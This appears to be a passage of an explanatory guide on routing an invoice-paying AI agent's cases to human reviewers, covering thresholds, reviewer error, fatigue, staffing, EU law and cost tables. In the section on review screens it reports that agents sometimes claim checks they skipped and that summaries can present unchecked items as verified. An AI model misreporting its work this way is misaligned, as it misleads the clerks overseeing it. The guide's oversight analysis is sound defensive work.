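In the invoice example, 99% of the 1,000 exceptions are correct after clerks review them. The combined reliability is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 99% = 99.45%, compared with 98.55% for the agent alone.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent on cases with known answers, and record whether each result was right and what the routing signal was. (A routing signal is the score used to decide which cases to escalate, here the agent's stated confidence.)
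2. Using half the cases, find the threshold that reaches the target with the fewest reviews.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Apply it to the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability is at or above the target.

The harness applies the threshold after the agent has finished its work, so the company can try many thresholds on the same saved runs. But a threshold may look cheapest in step 2 only by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required a threshold to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half. With this margin, 95% of the thresholds they selected for a range of targets met their targets on the second half, compared with 46% without it.

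One study tested 16 systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that data was missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases; instead, the researchers assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time.

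These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases reviewed, second half | Combined reliability | Lower limit | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
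| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

For Sonnet 5, the threshold sent 111 of the 375 cases in the second half to review and accepted the other 264, of which about 221 were right. Reviewers would get 90% of the 111 right, or about 100. That makes 321 correct cases out of 375, or 85.6%.

The published figures for each type of verdict imply that Sonnet 5 got about 282 of the 375 audits right by itself. It was therefore right on 84% of the accepted cases and 55% of those sent for review. The 111 reviews increased the number of correct audits by about 39, and 43 errors remained among the accepted cases.

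Chatrath and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than the other model. The two were almost equally accurate on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With 10,000 cases a month and $5 reviews, the difference would cost $4,800 a month. The gap was wider at an 80% target, where GPT-5.4 needed review on 59.2% of cases and the other model on 41.6%.

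The models were no longer nearly tied in accuracy on the second half, where the verdict figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right 75.2% of the time by itself and GPT-5.4 69.3%. The difference in review rates still reflects the quality of the models' confidence scores, because the researchers had set both thresholds on the first half. But a company choosing between the models on this evidence should expect them to differ in accuracy too.

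### Why some systems failed

GLM-5.2 was as accurate as the best systems on the first half, so the procedure gave it the lowest review rate. Its accuracy then fell to about 71.5% on the second half. Even perfect reviewers could not have corrected enough errors for it to qualify, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. To qualify, it would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review rate to 32%.

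Every Gemini 3.1 Pro case went to a person because the model used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them met the target on the first half. Coarse scores also distort comparisons at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better signal than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, but people had to review 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest threshold Qwen-3.7-Plus could use overshot the target by 11 points. Companies should therefore compare systems at several targets.

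The assumed accuracy of review also limits overall accuracy. None of the systems was more than 90% accurate on the cases it kept, so no mixture of accepted and reviewed cases could exceed 90%. At a target of 85%, every system needed review on more than 90% of cases. This is partly due to the safety margin, which required a threshold to reach 90% reliability on the first half before it could be chosen for an 85% target.

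Reviewers like these would add more errors to the invoice agent's work than they removed. If clerks reached the right answer on only 90% of invoices, having them review everything would raise the number of errors from 145 to 1,000. This assumption is harsher than assuming that clerks fix nine errors in ten, because it allows them to change correct answers to wrong ones. It lowers the escalation threshold to 90% − 5%, or 85%. The company therefore needs to measure both how many errors its clerks fix and how many they introduce.

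Chatrath and colleagues calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify. Reviewers would have to be right 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. When the researchers lowered the assumed accuracy to 80% and chose new thresholds, the average review rate over all systems and targets rose from 53% to 76%. With perfect reviewers, it was 39%.

The share of cases sent for review also depends on what counts as success. In about 22% of the runs, the agent made a serious error in reaching its verdict, sometimes when the verdict was right. Counting these runs as failures raised the average review rate to 70%, and two Gemini Flash models went from about 38% review to 100% at the 76% target. The manufacturer would likewise have to decide whether a correct payment counts as a failure when the agent justified it with the wrong contract.

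### What to test again after a change

READY ties each result to a particular model, harness, set of tools and mix of cases. The amount of retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | Invoice example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, target or assumed quality of review | Clerks' pay rises | Recalculate from the saved results |
| Definition of a correct result | A payment must now cite the right contract | Score the saved runs again, or rerun any that lack the necessary information |
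| Agent, tools or mix of cases | A new model, or invoices from a newly acquired business | Run the agent again and repeat the whole procedure |

If the company changes the threshold after seeing the results on the second half, it needs new cases to confirm the new threshold. The procedure also doesn't detect gradual change. Chatrath and colleagues recommend monitoring after launch but leave its design to others.

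### Asking in the middle of a run

READY's test made one decision per case, after the agent had finished. An agent can also stop partway through and ask. Pal and Bhattacharya, who studied the log of purchasing and payment cases, give a formula for the cost. In simplified notation, it is:

cost per case = *aT* + (*h* − *a*)*E* + *λW*

Here *T* is the number of decisions in the case, *E* the number that go to a person, and *W* the number the agent gets wrong on its own. An automated decision costs *a*, a human decision costs *h*, and *λ* is the penalty for an error. Escalating more decisions raises the second term and lowers the third.

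Their simulated agent, which always took the most common next action, shows the exchange. The table prices each human decision at the illustrative $5. It counts each case in which the agent departed from what staff had done as one $100 error, and leaves out the agent's own running cost:

| Uncertainty allowed before escalating | Human decisions per case | Cases with a departure | Human cost | Error cost | Total |
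|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 44.4% | $15.10 | $44.40 | $59.50 |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 50.4% | $11.30 | $50.40 | $61.70 |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 54.8% | $9.50 | $54.80 | $64.30 |

At these prices, the strictest setting is the cheapest. Going from 1.5 bits to 2.25 would save money only if a departure cost less than about $54. These totals are not a forecast, because a language model should make far fewer errors than this simple agent and some departures from the log would be harmless. But repeated questions can become expensive even with a better agent. Each interruption at full price costs as much as a complete review, so the harness should collect the agent's questions and ask the clerk all of them at once when it can.

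Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked out when an agent should stop and hand over its task. He studied a weak model that passes work to a stronger one, but the reasoning also applies to a person. Let *q* be the helper's chance of getting the case right, *k* the cost of each further step and *m* the number of steps left. Handing over costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*. Carrying on to the end costs *mk* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Handing over is cheaper when *p* is below:

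*q* − *c*/*w* + *mk*/*w*

If a clerk would make no mistakes on an invoice, an agent with 20 steps left at 2.5 cents each should keep it only if the agent's chance of getting it right is at least 95.5%. That threshold falls to 95% at the end. If a long case still needs $10.40 of model use and a clerk could do it for $5, the threshold is above 100%, so the agent should hand the case over immediately.

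This rule makes the agent ask for help too early because it ignores what the agent might learn next. Before searching the contract folder, the invoice agent may have only a 60% chance of being right about a price difference. Under the rule, it would escalate the invoice immediately, even though a search costing a few cents might find the amendment. The better method works backwards from the end of the run, comparing the cost of asking now with the expected cost of taking one more step and deciding again.

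In Shaikh's simulation, the weak model was right 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. The simple rule escalated 68% of tasks, mostly at the first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The better method escalated 40%, reached 96.0% and cost less. Its threshold stayed between 2% and 8% during the run, then jumped to 75% at the end. So when steps are cheap and harmless, the agent should nearly always continue and let the harness decide whether to escalate just before the payment. That conclusion doesn't cover irreversible actions earlier in the run, because only the final answer could do harm in the simulation.

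A small test with real models gave some support for stopping early. Shaikh ran a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 257 tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter version as its helper. Handing a task to the larger model as soon as estimated success fell below a fixed threshold brought accuracy to about 75%, with 30% fewer tokens than letting the small model finish first. Shaikh did not test the better method, and the models are very small and old. If the helper were a person, their time would also cost far more than the tokens saved.

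The formula assumes that the helper does equally well on every case, but in the test the larger model solved 81% of all the tasks and only 56% of those the smaller one had failed. Clerks may likewise be less accurate on escalated invoices than on ordinary ones, so the company should measure *q* on the invoices it escalates.

Wrong answers given with high confidence are harder to deal with. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. So a falling escalation rate can mean that the agent has improved or that it has become more confident in its mistakes.

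### Choosing a routing signal

READY works with any score that ranks cases, and a company can combine several:

| Signal | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One question to the agent | It can be high when the agent is wrong |
| Trained predictor | Hundreds or thousands of checked cases | It may stop working when the agent changes |
| Risk rules | Knowledge of which cases tend to go wrong | They miss errors in cases that look safe |
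| Random audits | Clerks' time | They find few errors per review |

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it was only modestly informative in the clinical audits. Its discrimination ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across systems, where 0.5 is chance, and was no better in the more accurate systems.

How and when the harness asks for the estimate also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work. Estimates made before the task, when the agent had less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the differences weren't always statistically significant. A low score can also trigger a cheaper step than human review. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), looking up more information or asking for clarification can prevent errors that a confidence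 estimate alone can't. For example, an invoice agent with a low score could search for a second amendment before involving a clerk.

A trained predictor combines several signals. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built one for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They fitted a simple statistical model to the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. They compared the predictor with single signals, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

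Their published scores imply these numbers of errors caught:

| Model and material | Errors in the test | Caught using the probability gap | Caught by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | 150 | 117 in 331 reviews | 105 in 148 reviews |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 150 | 117 in 315 reviews | 111 in 227 reviews |
| GPT-4o-mini, video | 45 | 43 in 107 reviews | 38 in 80 reviews |
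| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 45 | 30 in 90 reviews | 8 in 20 reviews |

The predictor wasted far fewer reviews on text, but it caught fewer errors in all four tests. Bachar and colleagues report that it cut costs by 71% for GPT-4o-mini on text. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts it. When the benefit is counted once, under their assumption that a review costs 64% as much as an error, the predictor was about 7% cheaper than reviewing nothing, and the probability gap was more expensive.

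An invoice review costs only 5% as much as an error, which makes the probability gap the better choice here. In the first row, it requires 183 more reviews than the predictor, costing $915, and catches 12 more errors, worth $1,200. In the last row, it catches 22 more errors for $350. The predictor might still do better with a threshold chosen for these costs, so the manufacturer should set its own threshold rather than copy one from another business.

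Leaving out stated confidence raised the reported costs by roughly 5–15%, which suggests that it added information the probabilities lacked. The models are now old. The predictor needed about 800 labelled cases for video and 3,500 for text. The manufacturer could get its labels from the trial month in which the agent and the clerks process the same invoices. It could also give the predictor signals from the run itself, such as the number of failed searches or whether two amendments matched.

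Risk rules need no training data. The manufacturer might send every credit note, new bank account and payment of $5,000 or more to a clerk. Chatrath and colleagues tested a similar rule, expecting it to waste reviews. It sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a person and used confidence to decide which of the rest to send. On average, it needed slightly less review than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because those verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes or no verdicts.

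The rule worked because of a pattern in those cases, and it would keep sending the same types of verdict to people even if the pattern disappeared. Confidence still helped separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones within each type, so there is a good case for using both the rule and confidence. Rules are also the simplest way to account for the cost of an error, which the agent's confidence doesn't measure. A 98% chance of being right is good enough when a mistake costs $100, but not when it costs $1,000.

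Random audits are an expensive way to find errors. At a 0.5% error rate among exact matches, a clerk would check 200 invoices, at a cost of $1,000, for each error found. But random audits are the only one of the four methods that reveals what the others miss. Without them, clerks stop seeing the invoices that the agent handles confidently, so nobody learns whether it still handles them well, and the data for retraining a predictor comes only from doubtful cases.

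The company could have clerks check a random sample of 299 accepted invoices each month for about $1,500. At an error rate of 0.5%, they would expect to find one or two errors, with five or more in only about 2% of months. If an outdated amendment pushed the rate up to 3%, they would find at least five about 95% of the time. Five or more errors would therefore be a reasonable signal to resume reviewing every exact match until someone finds the cause.

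## Making human review work

Escalating an invoice helps only if the clerk who receives it finds the error. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 exceptions were wrong, and reviewing them all cost $5,000. Each error costs $100, so the clerks have to fix at least half of the 100 errors to cover the cost of review. The 90% fix rate assumed in that example may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people who checked a coding agent's work fixed only 39% of the errors that the provided tests had missed. At that rate, the clerks would save the company $3,900, which is less than the $5,000 spent on review.

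### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the bracket supplier disputes the price. The contract price of $5.00 rises by 4% only for orders placed after 1 March. The manufacturer's purchase order is dated 27 February, but the supplier says it accepted the order on 2 March and has billed $5.20. The agent proposes to pay the full $2,080. A clerk might see either of these screens:

| | Poor screen | Good screen |
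|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Price difference resolved" | Pay $2,080. Without the increase, the bill would be $2,000. |
| Evidence | "Contract amendment found" | The clause about orders after 1 March, next to the purchase order dated 27 February and the supplier's e-mail about 2 March |
| Not checked | "All checks passed" | The agent didn't open two other files in the contract folder. |
| Choices | A large "Approve" button | Pay $2,080, pay $2,000, ask purchasing or reject |
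| Time | "41 invoices waiting" | Payment due in nine days |

With the poor screen, a clerk can confirm that 400 × $5.20 is $2,080, which doesn't help settle the dispute. The good screen puts the clause next to the two dates, so the clerk can see the problem within seconds.

Wang and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the proposed effect, the checks made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. They also warn that a summary can present unchecked items as verified. Agents sometimes claim to have completed checks they skipped, so the harness should use its own log of tool calls to list what was not checked.

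The clerk's refusal also has to stop the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, in which the software can record a rejection and still carry out the action. Approval should cover only the supplier, account and amount that the clerk saw. If the agent changes any of them afterwards, the harness should require a new approval.

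Changing the order in which the screen shows information may also help. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on "cognitive forcing", in which the interface makes people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's advice. They conclude that interface design affects how much people over-rely on that advice. For a disputed invoice, the clerk could decide which date counts as the order date before seeing the agent's proposal. This extra step would waste time on exact matches.

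### Why reviewers miss errors

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that failed the provided tests for another, and code that passed the tests but contained a silent error for the third. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

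They fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done some checking, but it often wasn't the right kind:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
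| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted check.

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal the error, and neither did a test with cancelled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund revealed it, because the total should have been zero. An invoice clerk needs equally specific checks, such as reading the carrier's delivery note when brackets may be missing.

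Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code. Even so, the six minutes assumed for an invoice may be too short for a dispute, and a review of 10.8 minutes would cost $9.

The 39% isn't a general detection rate, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the researchers planted the errors in small programs that participants had no stake in. A clerk who knows the supplier may catch more errors.

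### Approving one step at a time

Repeated approvals can wear reviewers down. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts, though these rates compare different people. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful, and Anthropic sells the automated check it compared them with.

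In normal use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The difference suggests that they think more about the direction of the work than about individual commands. But the high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most actions are safe, and they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

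A clerk will probably do better reviewing one well-documented payment decision than approving each of an agent's 20 steps. Surveys of developers are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

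People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

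Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions prevented errors. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

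This kind of supervision requires someone to watch the agent work. Nobody can do that for 10,000 invoices, so the manufacturer's clerks need a delay before payments go out, such as the wait for the 5 p.m. batch.

### When more review does harm

Escalating more cases to reviewers could let more errors through if they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes this argument using both measurements and simulation, but the claim rests on the simulation.

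Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, deliberately including many hard cases. A language model then labelled the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the three roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Since no people took part, the kappa score reflects how much the assigned role changed the model's judgement. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

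Turan also measured how well a language model's risk scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones. To catch every dangerous action, the system would have had to escalate almost every safe one, leaving much of the work to the human reviewer.

The simulation replaces that reviewer with a formula. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. At review number *ℓ*, reliability is:

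max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

For three values of *C*, Turan calculated the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the formula without fitting it to data from real reviewers, and says the result follows from the formula. The decline among Anthropic's testers is some evidence that fatigue is real, but they refused only 17% of dangerous commands to begin with, so the simulated reviewer is far too good at the start. A company therefore can't use these figures to decide what share of cases to escalate. They are a reason to have clerks review the largest and most doubtful payments first, while the clerks are fresh.

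Turan limits the argument to judgements without an objective answer. Most invoices have an objective answer, so the manufacturer can measure how many errors its own clerks miss at different times of day.

### Staffing the queue

Suppose the manufacturer's clerks review 3,000 of the 10,000 invoices a month while the company is gaining confidence in the agent. At six minutes each, the reviews take 300 hours and cost $15,000. If a clerk can spend six hours a day on reviews, 20 days a month, the work needs two and a half clerks. Three clerks can review 180 invoices a day, enough to cover the 150 that need review.

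If the review rate doubles, perhaps because a new model's confidence scores are lower, the work takes 600 hours and fully occupies five clerks. Three clerks would fall behind by 2,400 invoices in a month, and a new invoice would then wait about 13 working days. To keep up, they would have to cut each review to 3.6 minutes, which would probably make them miss more errors.

A short burst of alarms can also take a long time to clear. Suppose a faulty check flags 600 extra invoices in one day:

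| Clerks | Reviews possible per day | Spare reviews per day | Working days to clear the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 240 | 90 | 7 |
| 5 | 300 | 150 | 4 |

Sampling is cheaper than adding clerks, who each cost $6,000 a month in review time. If a clerk carefully checks 59 randomly chosen invoices from the burst and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below the 5% at which reviews pay for themselves, so the company can release the rest, apart from any large payments. Checking the sample takes one clerk about a day. If the clerk finds errors, the remaining invoices should wait for review.

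When the review queue is full, the harness should hold unreviewed invoices and never release payments automatically. A late payment may annoy a supplier, but it is easier to correct than a wrong one. The harness should put the invoices with the largest expected loss first and make sure that none passes its due date unnoticed.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

The manufacturer can't tell from approvals how many errors its clerks miss, but it can measure this by adding invoices with known errors to the queue. Each test invoice needs a hidden marker so that the harness blocks payment even if a clerk approves it.

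Real errors are too rare for a random sample to measure the detection rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, which is about models that grade other models' work, a sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Sixty planted errors a month would cost $300 in review time. If the clerks found 48, their measured detection rate would be 80%, and the true rate would probably be between 68% and 88%. The errors should include difficult ones, such as an expired amendment or a short delivery, because a test with only wrong totals would make the clerks look better than they are. A second clerk should also recheck some correct invoices to see how often reviewers introduce errors.

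Testing reviewers with planted errors may also make them more careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when they had just seen the agent's code fail its tests, but only one of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference is weak evidence. If the effect is real, regular planted errors would help keep clerks alert, but the measured detection rate would overstate how well clerks do without planted errors.

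Feedback may be more useful than reminders to be careful. After participants saw their first-round results, they fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. They got better at choosing what to check, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. The manufacturer could show clerks each planted error they missed, together with the document that would have revealed it.

### Keeping expertise alive

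If clerks see only exceptions, they get less practice with ordinary invoices and may become worse at noticing when something is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". Automation leaves people to supervise routine work but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

Knowledge of the work mattered in their study. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So a clerk who understands supplier contracts may be a better reviewer than someone who only has experience with agents.

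The evidence that people lose this knowledge is weaker. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code, but the survey didn't measure whether they had lost it.

The manufacturer can guard against the loss without adding much work. It already needs clerks to audit a random sample of 299 accepted invoices each month. If they work out each payment from the original documents before seeing the agent's answer, they practise on ordinary cases and can't simply go along with the agent. Each of the three clerks would check about five invoices a day. New clerks should process invoices by hand before they start reviewing the agent's work.

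Clerks can also help to write the agent's rules and choose its test cases. A clerk who helped to define "order date" will know why 27 February matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start overseeing agents as early as configuration and planning, and continue through verification.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, providers must supply each system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

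These duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that assesses individuals' creditworthiness does, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. A company would therefore need to check its obligations again if it extended its invoice agent to decide which private customers could pay in instalments.

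Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The coding study supports this concern, because participants knew the tests were incomplete and still missed most of the silent errors. A warning would do little to help a clerk who has a poorly designed screen and 3.6 minutes to review each invoice.

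### Whether human review will last

Anthropic's results support the view that companies will eventually stop relying on routine human approval. Its automated check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

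People have also needed to intervene less as agents have improved. In Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The opposing view is that capability alone shouldn't decide how much authority an agent has. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, whatever the agent is capable of. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, while keeping a minimum set of actions that always need approval. Dissanayake and colleagues add that having a person confirm the final step doesn't make human responsibility meaningful if that person doesn't understand the work.

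Which view is right depends on the purpose of the review. If clerks review invoices only to find errors, the company should stop routine reviews when they cost more than the agent's errors, and keep only random audits. An automated check may replace the clerks before then. But the purchasing manager might pay the disputed $80 to keep a good supplier, even if the contract doesn't require it, and the company may not want to delegate that choice to any agent.

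## Adding up the cost and seeing how it scales

Whether the manufacturer should use the agent depends on the cost of the whole process. The figures in this calculation are illustrative. The agent handles all twenty steps of each invoice and gets 90% of invoices right. Reviewers fix 90% of the errors in the invoices they check and leave correct invoices unchanged. Without the agent, a clerk spends 12 minutes on each invoice, at a cost of $10, and gets 2% of invoices wrong.

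### The monthly bill

| Who does the work | Processing | Review | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $100,000 | $0 | 200 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Agent alone | $5,000 | $0 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Agent, and clerks review everything | $5,000 | $50,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $65,000 |
| Agent, and clerks review a random 30% | $5,000 | $15,000 | 730 | $73,000 | $93,000 |
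| Agent, and clerks review the 30% that holds 70% of the errors | $5,000 | $15,000 | 370 | $37,000 | $57,000 |
| Agent, and clerks review the 30% that holds 85% of the errors | $5,000 | $15,000 | 235 | $23,500 | $43,500 |

The $57,000 is calculated like this:

1. The agent processes 10,000 invoices at $0.50 each, for $5,000.
2. Clerks review 3,000 of them at $5 each, for $15,000.
3. The agent makes 1,000 errors, and 700 of them are in the invoices the clerks review.
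4. The clerks fix 90% of those 700, or 630, which leaves 370 errors.
5. Those 370 errors cost $100 each, or $37,000.

As a formula, the monthly cost is:

*F* + *V* × [*m* + *rc* + *e*(1 − *sf*)*w*]

*F* is the fixed cost of building and upkeep (zero so far), *V* is the number of invoices, *m* is the model cost per invoice, *r* is the review rate and *c* is the cost of a review. *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that fall in reviewed invoices, *f* is the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and *w* is the cost of an error.

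A good routing signal saves far more money than a cheaper model. Using the weaker signal to choose which 3,000 invoices to review saves $36,000 a month compared with choosing at random, and using the better signal saves another $13,500. Even a free model would save only $5,000.

The $57,000 arrangement costs less than half as much as people alone, but it leaves 370 wrong payments instead of 200. A company that looked only at the total cost could miss that its payments had become less accurate.

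### Break-even volume

Building and maintaining the agent adds an illustrative $25,000 a month. Processing an invoice costs $12 with people alone, including the cost of their errors, and $5.70 with the $57,000 arrangement. The arrangement therefore saves $6.30 per invoice, which covers the added $25,000 at about 4,000 invoices a month (25,000/6.30).

| Invoices a month | People alone | Agent with 30% review | Agent, per invoice |
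|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $12,000 | $30,700 | $30.70 |
| 4,000 | $48,000 | $47,800 | $11.95 |
| 10,000 | $120,000 | $82,000 | $8.20 |
| 100,000 | $1,200,000 | $595,000 | $5.95 |

Processing more invoices spreads the fixed cost, but the total cost of reviews and errors grows with the number of invoices. The cost per invoice stays above $5.70 however large the company gets, and $5.20 of that is review and errors.

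The break-even point is about 3,300 invoices with the better signal, 4,500 if clerks review everything, and almost 17,000 with no review. At 10,000 invoices a month, the manufacturer can therefore afford to begin with full review, which costs $90,000 including upkeep.

These savings are mostly clerks' time, which falls from 2,000 hours a month to 300. But the company saves money only if it pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for the clerks.

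### Longer cases

If an agent completes 90% of 20-step cases and its errors compound, it completes 81% of 40-step cases and 59% of 100-step cases. The model bill grows even faster than the number of steps because the harness resends the history each time. The table leaves out caching and keeps everything else the same, including the cost of a review:

| Steps | Agent's errors | Model use | Total with 30% review | Total with full review |
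|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $57,000 | $65,000 |
| 40 | 1,900 | $17,600 | $102,900 | $86,600 |
| 100 | 4,095 | $104,000 | $270,500 | $195,000 |

At 40 steps, full review is already cheaper than letting clerks skip some invoices, because about 8% of the skipped invoices would be wrong. Caching would cut the model bill for 100 steps to about $12,000, but it wouldn't remove any errors.

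The comparison with people is less clear, because a case with five times as many steps would also take a person longer to process, and it would take longer to review. If people's processing cost also rose fivefold and they still got 2% of cases wrong, using people would cost $520,000. An agent can therefore suit a long workflow even if it often fails, as long as someone can check the result much faster than they could do the work.

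### A higher target

With 30% review, the agent and clerks together get 96.3% of invoices right. To raise that figure, the clerks have to review invoices that are less likely to be wrong:

| Correct after review | Reviews a month | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 3,000 | $57,000 |
| 98% | 7,400 | $62,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | $65,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | $106,000 |

Matching the 98% accuracy of people alone costs another $5,000 a month, and getting to 99% costs $3,000 more. Clerks miss a tenth of the errors, so even full review leaves 100 wrong payments. Reaching 99.9% requires a second clerk to check every invoice, which costs $50,000 and prevents 90 errors, or $556 per error. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second clerk catches 90% of the errors the first one missed, although the second is likely to miss them too.

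### More expensive errors

The best arrangement also depends on what a wrong payment costs:

| Cost of an error | People alone | Agent alone | 30% review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $104,000 | $25,000 | $27,400 | $57,000 |
| $100 | $120,000 | $105,000 | $57,000 | $65,000 |
| $500 | $200,000 | $505,000 | $205,000 | $105,000 |
| $1,000 | $300,000 | $1,005,000 | $390,000 | $155,000 |

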